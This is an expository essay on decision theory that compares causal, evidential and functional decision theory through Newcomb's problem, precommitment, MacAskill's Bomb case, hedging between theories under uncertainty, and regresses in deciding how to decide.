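The hitchhiker could solve her problem by signing a contract that a court would enforce. CDT recommends signing it in the desert, where her signature causes the driver to believe her, but recommends against signing it in the city, where signing would only cost her $1,000.

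The timing matters in the same way in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has not yet studied a follower of CDT, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000, the amount by which one-boxers come out ahead on average, to bind herself to taking one box. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, she should refuse the binding even if it is free, because it would make her leave $1,000 behind.

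Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea of binding oneself to a choice in advance to show how Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion case. A follower of CDT would turn down an offer to bind herself never to smoke, even before any cancer had spread, because binding herself can change what a predictor does but not whether she has a lesion.

Followers of EDT also have reason to limit their own later choices. When both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that seeing the money will lead her to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice could lead people to pay to avoid accurate information. They add that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and money, and that an agent who simply acts as she would have bound herself to act needs neither.

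The power to bind oneself can also be harmful. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a case in which a transparent box is empty and an opaque box holds $100 if a predictor expects the agent to take it alone. After choosing, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She may also toss a coin to decide which boxes to take. The predictor can foresee everything except how the coin lands.

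If she makes her choices one at a time, she can take one box, bet that the prediction was right and collect $125. If she could settle both choices at once, she couldn't settle on that plan, because deciding on it would make her sure that the box was full, and she would then rather take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. The only plan she could settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the power to bind herself costs her $50 because the predictor foresees how she would use it.

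### What a self-modifying agent would become

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that uses CDT to rewrite its own decision procedure doesn't bind itself once and never need to do so again. They imagine a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

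Before the program is copied, CDT recommends that it rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will then cooperate too and the program will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT treats the copy's choice as independent of the program's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the program's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects. The program now has no reason to rewrite itself, so it defects, and so does its copy.

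At any time *t*, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to always do what would have been best, counting only what its choices could cause from *t* onwards. The rewritten program does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after *t*, but no better than before in problems that began earlier. For example, if it rewrites itself on Tuesday, it will take one box when the predictor studies it on Wednesday, but both boxes when the predictor studied it on Monday.

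An opponent could exploit a program that has not bound itself in advance. Suppose a researcher can release a virus that will cost both him and the program $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. A program that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if the program could bind itself to refuse before he studies it, CDT would recommend doing so, and he would then have no reason to release the virus.

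In a version that Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the program's original code. The program can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. If he could predict from the old code that the program would bind itself to refuse, he wouldn't release the virus. But CDT recommends against binding, because nothing the program does now can affect what he infers from the old code. If the program is sure that he will release the virus anyway, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being bound, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying.

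Old predictions are less of a problem for people than for programs, because nobody has a detailed record of how a person's mind worked years ago, while a program's original code may well survive. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a designer can't rely on a program that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) to find a satisfactory decision procedure by improving itself.

### Theories that advise against their own use

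Parfit thought that a theory of rationality could be true even if it implied that people should not use it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adapts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. A theory can correctly imply both, and if the man does better for having taken the drug, that is the result the theory predicted.

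Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of choice endorses it. They see some merit in the fact that CDT reveals its own flaws, but they think a theory that recommends replacing itself as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct one. They also argue that everyone should be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. It would be odd, they say, if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children for fear that the children would adopt the correct theory and do worse.

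MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope she followed any other theory. He suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to characters. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

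This position is consistent but awkward for the hitchhiker. It implies that she should become someone who pays while she is in the desert, even though paying will be irrational once she reaches the city. If she is still free to reconsider there, she should keep the money, but a driver who predicts well would have foreseen that and left her behind. She benefits from a better character only if it is strong enough to make her do what her theory classifies as a mistake.

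### Reasons not to reopen a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls cases like these *dynamic choice problems*, in which a series of choices serves a person badly although each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Contracts and drugs are external solutions. Several philosophers have argued that a rational person can do without them, because she may have good reason not to reopen a question she has settled.

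David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argues that the solution lies in the agent's disposition. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her at each moment. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumes only that people can judge each other's dispositions better than chance.

How much better they need to do depends on the payoffs and on the share of people who are constrained. Suppose the payoffs are those of the program's game and half of all people are constrained. Two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A constrained person mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained person 20% of the time, and he then exploits her.

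- Constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.3
- Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

If she makes the mistake 30% of the time, the constrained person gets 1.25 and the straightforward one gets 1.3. The freedom to cheat is therefore a disadvantage only where others can detect it well enough. MacAskill similarly points out that a predictor may not examine how a person decides. If a predictor has noticed only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, an Englishwoman gains nothing by becoming someone who never reconsiders.

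Gauthier also holds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, which Parfit denies. In a 1994 article, Gauthier added a limit: a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker should pay, because without the plan she would be dead. By the same test, you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But if someone plans to refuse all blackmail and a blackmailer threatens her anyway, refusing leaves her worse off than if she had never made the plan, so the test lets her give in. A blackmailer who knows that she follows the test can count on her giving in.

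Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defends resolute choice, which would also protect the dean's candidate. On his account, picking a plan changes what a person prefers to do when the time comes. McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better by their own standards, since they get the benefits of binding themselves without paying for contracts.

Schwarz objects in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that a person controls only what she does now, so she should treat her later acts as if they were somebody else's. Two players who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the fact that a whole plan would have been best gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay once she is in the city. McClennen's resolute chooser denies that her later self is like another person. This is their main dispute, and comparing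 payoffs doesn't settle it, because Schwarz accepts that the plan would have left her better off.

Michael Bratman and Richard Holton defend a more modest kind of firmness. Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future acts, they do better if they don't reconsider most of their decisions unless something unexpected comes up. Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), focuses mainly on temptation. Someone who has resolved to skip dessert may find, when the trolley arrives, that she sincerely believes one slice will do no harm. It can be rational for her not to reconsider then, because she will judge the question badly.

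Bratman's and Holton's reasons don't carry over easily to the hitchhiker. A person who gives in to temptation usually regrets it later, and Bratman thinks this distinguishes temptation from the toxin case. Someone who has been paid and leaves the vial alone will be glad of it the next day, so Bratman thinks she shouldn't drink. The hitchhiker's judgement isn't distorted in the city either, since she is right that paying gains her nothing. Bratman and Holton give her a reason to distrust second thoughts that are likely to be wrong, but hers harm her because the driver can foresee them.

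Another solution is to change her values and keep her decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that a follower of CDT will cooperate with her twin if she cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as her own, and that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Similarly, if breaking a promise is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $2,000, CDT recommends paying the $1,000. She then has nothing to override and can honestly promise to pay. Many real people seem to have such feelings. But this solution doesn't help those who lack them, and few people have feelings that would make them drink a toxin when the billionaire doesn't care whether they drink it.

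### A bomb in the left-hand box

So far, the person who won't reconsider has done better. In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's critique, she dies. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will set her on fire and kill her slowly if she takes it. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying the prediction was Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

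Suppose this death is as bad for the agent as losing $1 billion. We can value the two choices as policies before the prediction, or as acts once she has seen the bomb.

| | As a policy, before the prediction | As an act, once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −10⁻²⁴ × $1 billion = −$10⁻¹⁵ | −$1 billion |
| Take Right | about −$100 | −$100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless the death is worse than losing $10²⁶. If all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had faced this case and followed that policy, they would together have saved about $10 trillion, and the chance that even one of them would have burned is about one in ten trillion. But for someone looking at the bomb, Left means certain death and Right costs $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left.

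MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When a person knows which state she is in and exactly what payoff each act will bring, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks that any plausible theory must satisfy this principle and that FDT's advice in Bomb is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He adds that a principle about near certainty would do just as well, in case someone objects that a careful reasoner is never completely certain.

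Schwarz made a similar complaint about blackmail in 2018. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect them to refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because the blackmailer has already made his threat and you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

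Schwarz adds a case in which following FDT doesn't even look good on average. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a follower of CDT in the same position stays childless and happy. One reader replied that FDT at least makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here.

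Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, defends taking Left. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should then be judged by how well its followers do on average across all the ways the set-up could turn out. As Bomb is described, someone who takes Left will almost never face the note and the bomb. On this view, her death is like losing a bet at extremely favourable odds, which doesn't show that the bet was a mistake.

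MacAskill had objected in advance that judging choices by earlier expectations leads to absurd results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy from the start was to choose whichever she turned out to like. A policy can take account of new information, and the best one usually recommends what a person would choose after learning it. The two differ only when something else depends on how she would respond to the information, as the predictor's decision about the bomb does.

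The comparison with a bet helps Demski less than it seems to. Someone who loses a good bet usually chose it before knowing the result, whereas the agent in Bomb knows the result and can still decline. Demski has shown that the agent would have done better to be someone who takes Left, but MacAskill can accept that, since he assesses characters separately from acts. They disagree about whether the best policy still determines the right act once she knows the result.

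Another reader noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it took Left, so the bomb is there only because the predictor erred. Taking Right on seeing the bomb then has no effect on the prediction, and even a policy-based theory recommends it. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, because the simulation ends at once, but that she will burn if she is real and takes Left. So she should take Right. A defender replied that even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. But she hasn't bound herself, and the first reader didn't know how to show that her selfish values were wrong.

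The policy calculation also depends heavily on the predictor's reliability. At the values in the table, Left is the better policy only if the chance of error is below about one in ten million. Nobody could have enough evidence to be that sure of a stranger's note, let alone to be sure of the one in a trillion trillion that MacAskill stipulates. Anyone who actually faced a bomb would have good reason to think she had been misinformed about the predictor, and with realistic doubts, FDT would probably recommend Right. This doesn't answer MacAskill, who is entitled to stipulate the error rate, but it limits what his case shows about how a person should form habits.

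### Keeping faith with one's past self

A recent proposal keeps FDT's recommendations but stops treating them as a theory of rational choice. It distinguishes which act is best now from which commitments it would have been good to make. On this view, a person can make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to doing. When she pays the driver or refuses a blackmailer, she is being loyal to her past self, like someone who gets up early because she told herself to the night before. In Bomb, she would take Left in terror and grief, knowing it was the worst thing she could do for herself. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment with a bomb in front of her is a psychological question.

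The proposal makes FDT's advice easier to understand, since people do sometimes keep promises even when doing so harms them badly, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that she can change the past. But it doesn't explain why she should be loyal enough to a past self to burn alive when nobody else is relying on her. It also can't give her the benefits of firmness if her loyalty would fail at the last moment, because a predictor who simulates her would see it fail and put the bomb in Left.

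People who keep their promises usually allow for exceptions, and some exceptions do little harm. The hitchhiker can reserve the right not to pay if an armed robber is waiting at the cash machine. If the chance of this is one in ten thousand, the exception costs the driver ten cents on average, so he will still rescue her. But she can't reserve the right to keep the money whenever paying gains her nothing, because once she is in the city, paying will never gain her anything.

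In Bomb, an exception for visible bombs cancels the whole policy, because the policy matters only when she sees a bomb. The exception costs her $100. That is a reasonable price for a monitor that will stop her from taking the box with the bomb, for anyone who thinks the predictor's chance of error might be above one in ten million.

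## Uncertainty between theories and the regress of higher-level checks

An agent who makes an exception for visible bombs still trusts FDT in every other case. She could instead admit that she doesn't know which decision theory is correct and weight each one by how much she trusts it. On this proposal, she uses judgement to set the weights. The weights and the values each theory assigns to her options then determine her choice, so she has nothing to override.

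### Giving each theory a weight

Nozick made a proposal of this kind in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. He had noticed that people's answers to Newcomb's problem change with the amounts in the boxes. He suggested multiplying an act's causal expected utility by one weight and its evidential expected utility by another, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. He thought both principles were legitimate and intended the weights as measures of each one's force, not as probabilities.

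MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that a theory of choice should take account of doubts about decision theory itself. He motivates this view only briefly, and argues mainly for what follows if it is correct. His weights are credences, so they would go to 100% and zero if the agent learned which theory was correct. If c is her credence in EDT and the rest of her credence is in CDT, the value of an act A is

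c × (value of A by EDT) + (1 − c) × (value of A by CDT)

This is a *higher-level theory*, a rule for choosing when one is unsure which decision theory is correct.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT values one-boxing at $979,000 more than two-boxing, and CDT values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing. One-boxing therefore has the higher total if c × $979,000 is greater than (1 − c) × $1,000, which is true whenever c is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure of CDT should take one box. (This treats value as proportional to money. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1 million, which puts his own threshold nearer 1%.)

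The same sum gives a sensible answer when the amount in the transparent box goes up. If that box holds T dollars, the stakes are $980,000 − T under EDT and T under CDT, so the agent should leave it only if T is less than c × $980,000. At even credence the cutoff is $490,000, so she avoids both extremes that Schmidtz and Wright found absurd, two-boxing for one dollar and leaving $979,000 behind.

### Do people already weigh the theories?

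MacAskill thinks that people's verdicts reflect this kind of hedging. Suppose the opaque box may hold a cure for a million dying children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems plainly wrong. Now suppose the gum is in the opaque box along with any cure, and the transparent box holds an identical cure. Giving up a guaranteed cure for a better chance at some gum seems just as wrong, although EDT recommends it.

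He also tried the problem with $10 in the transparent box and $20 in the opaque one if the predictor expects one-boxing. The same amount is then at stake under each theory, and he feels almost no pull towards one-boxing. He starts to feel it when the opaque box may hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. With a perfect predictor, someone with a 5% credence in EDT would switch to one-boxing at that ratio.

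A 5% credence in EDT would also explain two verdicts that most people accept but that seem to conflict, namely that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case and should not press the psychopath button. MacAskill estimates that EDT's stake is about 10 times CDT's in the smoking lesion case and more than 99 times CDT's in the button case. The thresholds for following EDT are then about 9% and below 1%, so someone at 5% would smoke but not press the button. With the figures Arntzenius used for the button case, however, CDT favours pressing by 8.9 and EDT favours refraining by 89. That ratio is only 10 to 1, so someone at 5% would press.

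In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues mention their own study, in which people were more likely to one-box when EDT had more at stake. But a follower of CDT who suspects that her choice determines what is in the box would behave the same way. She has to give this a probability above one in a thousand, almost the same threshold as for doubts about CDT. MacAskill replies that he would still one-box if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. That change raises both thresholds to 1%, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

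### Reasons to hedge

People may hedge between decision theories without being right to do so. Perhaps they should do what the correct theory recommends, even if they don't know which theory that is. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments against this view that don't depend on the strength of anyone's intuitions about the gum case.

In the first case, the transparent box holds $980,000. Both choices now have an expected value of $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is better by $980,000 under CDT. For someone who is 90% sure of EDT, taking both boxes is no worse by EDT's standard and much better by CDT's, so it seems clear that she should take both. But if EDT is correct and only the correct theory matters, the two choices are equally good.

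The second argument imagines a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. EDT ranks buying the book and then one-boxing below just one-boxing, and CDT ranks buying it and then two-boxing below just two-boxing, so whichever theory is correct recommends against buying the book. Yet the book is a bargain for someone evenly divided between the two theories. Without it she takes one box, which is a $1,000 mistake if CDT is correct, so she should value the book at up to 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

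Hedging can mean choosing an act that every theory counts as a mistake. If someone faces the two cure problems at once, EDT recommends leaving both transparent boxes and CDT recommends taking both. Weighing the theories recommends leaving the gum and taking the cure. She knows that neither theory ranks this choice best, but it avoids any chance of losing a million lives for a stick of gum. MacAskill counts this case against Nozick because, if Nozick's total is the true theory, her act is simply right, and we could not say that it would have been wrong had she known more.

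It is less clear what kind of "should" this is. In ethics, we can say that a person uncertain about morality *rationally* ought to hedge although she *morally* ought to do something else. A decision theory is already about what a person rationally ought to do, so we can't draw that distinction here. MacAskill and colleagues leave the question open.

Weighing the theories also doesn't always protect people from exploitation. In the two-box sale, CDT values the better box at 50 cents or more above its price, and EDT values it at 25 cents below. If c is the buyer's confidence in EDT, the weighted value of buying is at least 0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.25 × c dollars, which is positive when c is below two-thirds. Someone who is 60% confident in EDT still buys, and loses as much on average as someone who follows CDT alone.

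### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* uses hedging to argue that altruistic people should usually follow EDT even if they think it is probably false. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one box is sure to hold one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds ten doses or none. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then by EDT, taking only the second box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1. Taking only the second box therefore saves 8.8 more lives by EDT, while taking both saves one more by CDT. Someone with only 1% credence in EDT should still take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1.

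Suppose that other people who reason much as you do face similar boxes, perhaps in the distant future. Your choice doesn't affect theirs, so CDT still has one life at stake. But your choice is evidence about theirs, and an altruist also cares about the lives they save. The recommendation reverses if those lives make EDT's stake 11.25 times as large. If your taking one box makes each of these people one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be more, since by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. The argument applies equally to FDT, which also takes account of people who decide alike.

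If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many people who decide as you do. As you consider ever larger regions around you, the amount at stake according to EDT grows without limit, while the amount at stake according to CDT stays the same. On one leading way of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero then outweighs all your remaining credence. MacAskill and colleagues warn that every account of infinite value, including this one, faces grave problems.

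### Whether the theories share a scale

These sums assume that one can subtract a loss calculated with CDT from a gain calculated with EDT. Such comparisons between theories are notoriously difficult in ethics. For example, someone torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids using people as means has no obvious way to say how many lives equal one violation.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that EDT and CDT use the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities. A life saved is therefore worth the same in both, and the theories give an act the same value whenever its causal and evidential probabilities coincide. This is a good answer for these two theories, but it is harder to extend to a rule that ranks acts only by their worst outcomes, or to one that assigns acts no numerical value.

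Critics may still object that this scale unfairly favours EDT, much as a similar scale favours total over average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism values the average. If the two are scaled to agree about a world with one person, then giving everyone in a world of a billion people one more unit of welfare counts for a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. The stakes are never higher on the average view, so including it makes practically no difference.

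MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which the stakes are higher for CDT than for EDT. You can win $10,000 for a good charity from the transparent box and perhaps $20,000 more from the opaque one. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces boxes with half those amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. According to CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. According to EDT, taking only the opaque box would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but his winnings cancel half of that advantage and leave $4,800. Hedging therefore favours taking only the opaque box only if your credence in EDT is above about 68%.

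So the scale doesn't guarantee that EDT always determines the choice. But its defenders expect cases like the evil twin's to be rare, and a central claim of their argument is that the stakes are usually higher under EDT. Their only reply to the objection that one theory outweighs another is that whether this happens depends on what the world is like.

The objection is easier to see in Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone is almost certain that utility has a ceiling. On that view, the $5,000 donation is better than the roll of the trillion-sided die by about one life. She also gives a small credence to the view that utility has no ceiling, on which paying the stranger is worth 100 million lives. If both views assign one life a value of 1, she should pay as long as that credence is more than one in 100 million. Weighing the theories therefore leads her back to the verdict she adopted a ceiling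 to avoid.

She could prevent this by rescaling each theory's figures so that every theory has the same amount at stake in every choice. But when choosing between two acts, she would then always follow whichever theory she thinks more probable. At 51% credence in CDT, she would take the gum and probably lose the cure. Weighing was attractive because it takes account of how much is at stake under each theory, but this also allows a theory with huge stakes to determine her choice.

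### What justifies the higher-level theory

Someone who always chooses the act with the highest weighted value is applying a rule mechanically, as a follower of CDT does, though her rule is more complicated. She can be unsure about that rule too.

Even the causal and evidential versions of the same higher-level theory can disagree. In MacAskill's example, Sophie is 51% confident in EDT and 49% confident in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives according to both theories, while taking both boxes is worth 1 million according to EDT and 3 million according to CDT. Sophie regards herself as typical, and she thinks typical people's choices in such cases are good evidence about which theory is correct. If she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%. The causal version uses her current credences, which give taking both boxes an expected value of 1.98 million lives, so it recommends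 taking one. The evidential version recommends taking both, because the credences she would have after doing so raise that value to 2.2 million.

- With the credences she has now, taking both is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million, so she should take one box.
- With the credences she would have after taking both, it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, so she should take both.

The first sum is causal, since her act can't change which theory is correct, and the second is evidential. MacAskill uses this case to argue against EDT, because the evidential version foreseeably saves fewer lives. But a person who isn't sure which version to use needs a third-level theory to choose between them, and perhaps a fourth-level theory to choose among third-level theories.

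On *My Favourite Theory*, a more ordinary rival, one follows the theory one thinks most probable and ignores the rest, so one needs no common scale for comparing them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that one shouldn't rule this approach out completely. They also call the regress a major challenge, and their argument assumes that it can be solved.

Weighing and My Favourite Theory can favour different choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT. Weighing favours one-boxing by 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800, while My Favourite Theory follows CDT and favours two-boxing by $1,000. Suppose also that, at every level above the first, she has 40% credence in weighing and 60% in My Favourite Theory. The table gives the advantage of one-boxing at each level.

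| Level | By weighing | By My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8,800 | −$1,000 |
| 3 | $2,920 | −$1,000 |
| 4 | $568 | −$1,000 |
| 5 | −$373 | −$1,000 |

At the fifth level both rules recommend two-boxing, and nothing changes after that. If she had given weighing 70% instead, both would have recommended one-boxing from the third level on. The regress is harmless in each case because she can stop once all the rules she takes seriously recommend the same choice. But in the first case, she would have one-boxed if she had adopted weighing at the second level and stopped there.

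### When the levels converge

Philip Trammell, whose work MacAskill and colleagues cite on this problem, has proved that the levels converge under certain conditions. The agent must take only finitely many theories seriously, and each must assign a value to every act. Small changes in a theory's inputs must produce only small changes in its outputs. The correct theory must be the same at every level. When her theories disagree about an act's value, its value for her must lie strictly between the lowest and highest values they assign.

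In one example, a gamble has an even chance of being worth 0 or 1. The agent divides her credence equally between expected value and a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst outcome. She applies each rule to the gamble, which gives two values. She then applies each rule to those two values, and repeats the process at each higher level.

| Level | Expected value | Cautious rule |
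|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The gap between the columns shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and both columns approach one third. If the alternative is a guaranteed 0.3, the rules disagree at the first level, but from the second level on they agree that the gamble is better. If the alternative is exactly one third, they disagree at every finite level. Even then, the agent doesn't have to work through every level, because a short calculation gives her the limit.

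The argument depends mainly on the condition that values must lie strictly between the extremes. A rule that values each act at its worst possible figure breaks this condition, and even a little credence in such a rule can eventually determine the ranking. Suppose she is 99% confident in expected value and 1% confident in the worst-case rule at every level. One act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, while the other is certainly worth 0.0001. The first act's expected value is 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second and 0.99³ at the third, and by the 917th level both rules rank it below the other act. If she also has some credence in a best-case rule, the range of values never narrows.

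Convergence also depends on using the same scale at every level. MacAskill describes an agent who divides her credence between expected value and a rule that takes square roots of gains. Her preferred act switches at each level forever, and he thinks there may be no fact about what is most rational for her. Trammell replies that the switching comes from rescaling the figures after each step, which he doesn't allow.

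Anyone who relies on his result has to be certain that its conditions hold, and Trammell concedes that such certainty may be rare. He also assumes that the agent's acts give her no evidence about the state of the world. The proof therefore applies to uncertainty about how much risk to take, but not to the dispute between CDT and EDT.

### Left, Right or Calculate

A reasoner who has no doubts about decision theory can face a different regress, because thinking takes time and effort. Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* gives an argument that such a reasoner should never calculate. She can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out whether Left or Right has the higher expected utility and then taking that option.

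Suppose Left is worth 6 to her and Right 5, and calculating first lowers either value by 1. Calculating and then going Left is worth 5, calculating and then going Right is worth 4, and going Left at once is worth 6. Whatever the figures, calculating leads to an act she could have taken directly without the loss. Schwarz assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world, which seems right, since her own probabilities and utilities determine the result.

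One reply is that Left and Right don't belong on the same list as Calculate. Calculating is a way of reaching a decision, so a walker at a fork in the road should compare it with other ways, such as trusting her instincts. But if she has to choose a way of deciding before she can decide anything, she must first choose a way of making that choice, and so on. Schwarz points out that people don't go through an infinite series of such choices. The walker really can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate, and if she can simply choose to calculate, she can presumably simply go left.

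Schwarz finds it more promising to reply that the argument describes someone who already has the answer. In the standard model, an agent who knows her own probabilities and utilities also knows everything that follows from them, including which act is best, so she never needs to calculate. Real people have to work this out, and it isn't obvious that maximising expected utility is the right standard for deciding when they should think. Schwarz concludes that we first need a good model of agents with limited powers of reasoning. Herbert Simon called for such a model in the 1950s, when he proposed to study behaviour compatible with "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

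### Putting a price on thought

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a reasoner should maximise expected utility after deducting for the time and effort of thinking, which he called "type II rationality". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea for programs and called it *metareasoning*. Their programs treat each computation as an act, whose value is how much it is expected to improve the program's eventual choice, minus the loss from the time it takes.

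Suppose the walker's rough estimates are 6 for Left and 5 for Right. She thinks a careful calculation has a 20% chance of putting Right at 9 and an 80% chance of putting it at 4. If she calculates, she will go Right in the first case and Left in the second, for an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. Calculating is therefore worthwhile if it loses her less than 0.6 in value. Schwarz's argument doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't yet know what her own beliefs and values imply and would find out by calculating.

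She still has to estimate the 20% figure, which also takes thought. Russell and Wefald's programs limit the computation needed for this second estimate by judging one computation at a time, as if they had to act immediately afterwards, and they can use statistics from earlier problems. This shortcut causes mistakes when two computations are worthless separately but valuable together, because a program that considers them one at a time will do neither. The designer accepts some of these mistakes because the extra computation needed to avoid them would outweigh the benefit.

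Economists and philosophers have also asked whether deciding how to decide must go on forever. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser (1988) wrote about infinite regressions in the theory of optimising, and Holly Smith (1991) asked whether there is a regress problem at all. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addressed a complaint about economists' models of limited reasoners. If an agent can't find the best act, it seems inconsistent to assume that he finds the best procedure for choosing an act, or the best procedure for choosing a procedure. Lipman continued this series of procedures past every finite level and showed that it yields a single model of how the agent perceives all his options, including every way of refining those perceptions. In that model, the agent takes the option that seems best to him.

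This supports the economist's assumption but doesn't give the agent a method. The option that seems best to him may be a poor choice, and nobody could work through the levels one by one. The philosopher Hanti Lin concluded, more practically, that deliberation has to stop after finitely many steps and may justifiably stop once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than acting.

### Three places to stop

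An agent who goes up the levels may find that they converge, which gives her a reason to stop that doesn't depend on which level she happened to reach. In many choices they will converge early. Sophie's two sums differ only because her act is evidence about which theory is correct, and acts are almost never evidence of that kind. But convergence requires a shared scale and rules that produce compromises, which the agent has to take for granted.

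She can also stop at a default that needs no further justification. Some philosophers hold that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about norms. Brian Weatherson places it at the lowest level, and thinks there is no right or wrong way to respond to doubts about which norm is correct. Christian Tarsney places it one level higher, where a person's choice is justified if she has in some sense tried her best to act correctly given her doubts. Weatherson's view is simple, but it gives her no reason to buy the $5 book. Tarsney's does, though it doesn't settle whether trying one's best means weighing theories or following a favourite. Russell and Wefald's programs also run on a default, but justifying it is up to the designer, who can test how well it works. Nobody can test a default for Newcomb's problem this way without first deciding what counts as doing well.

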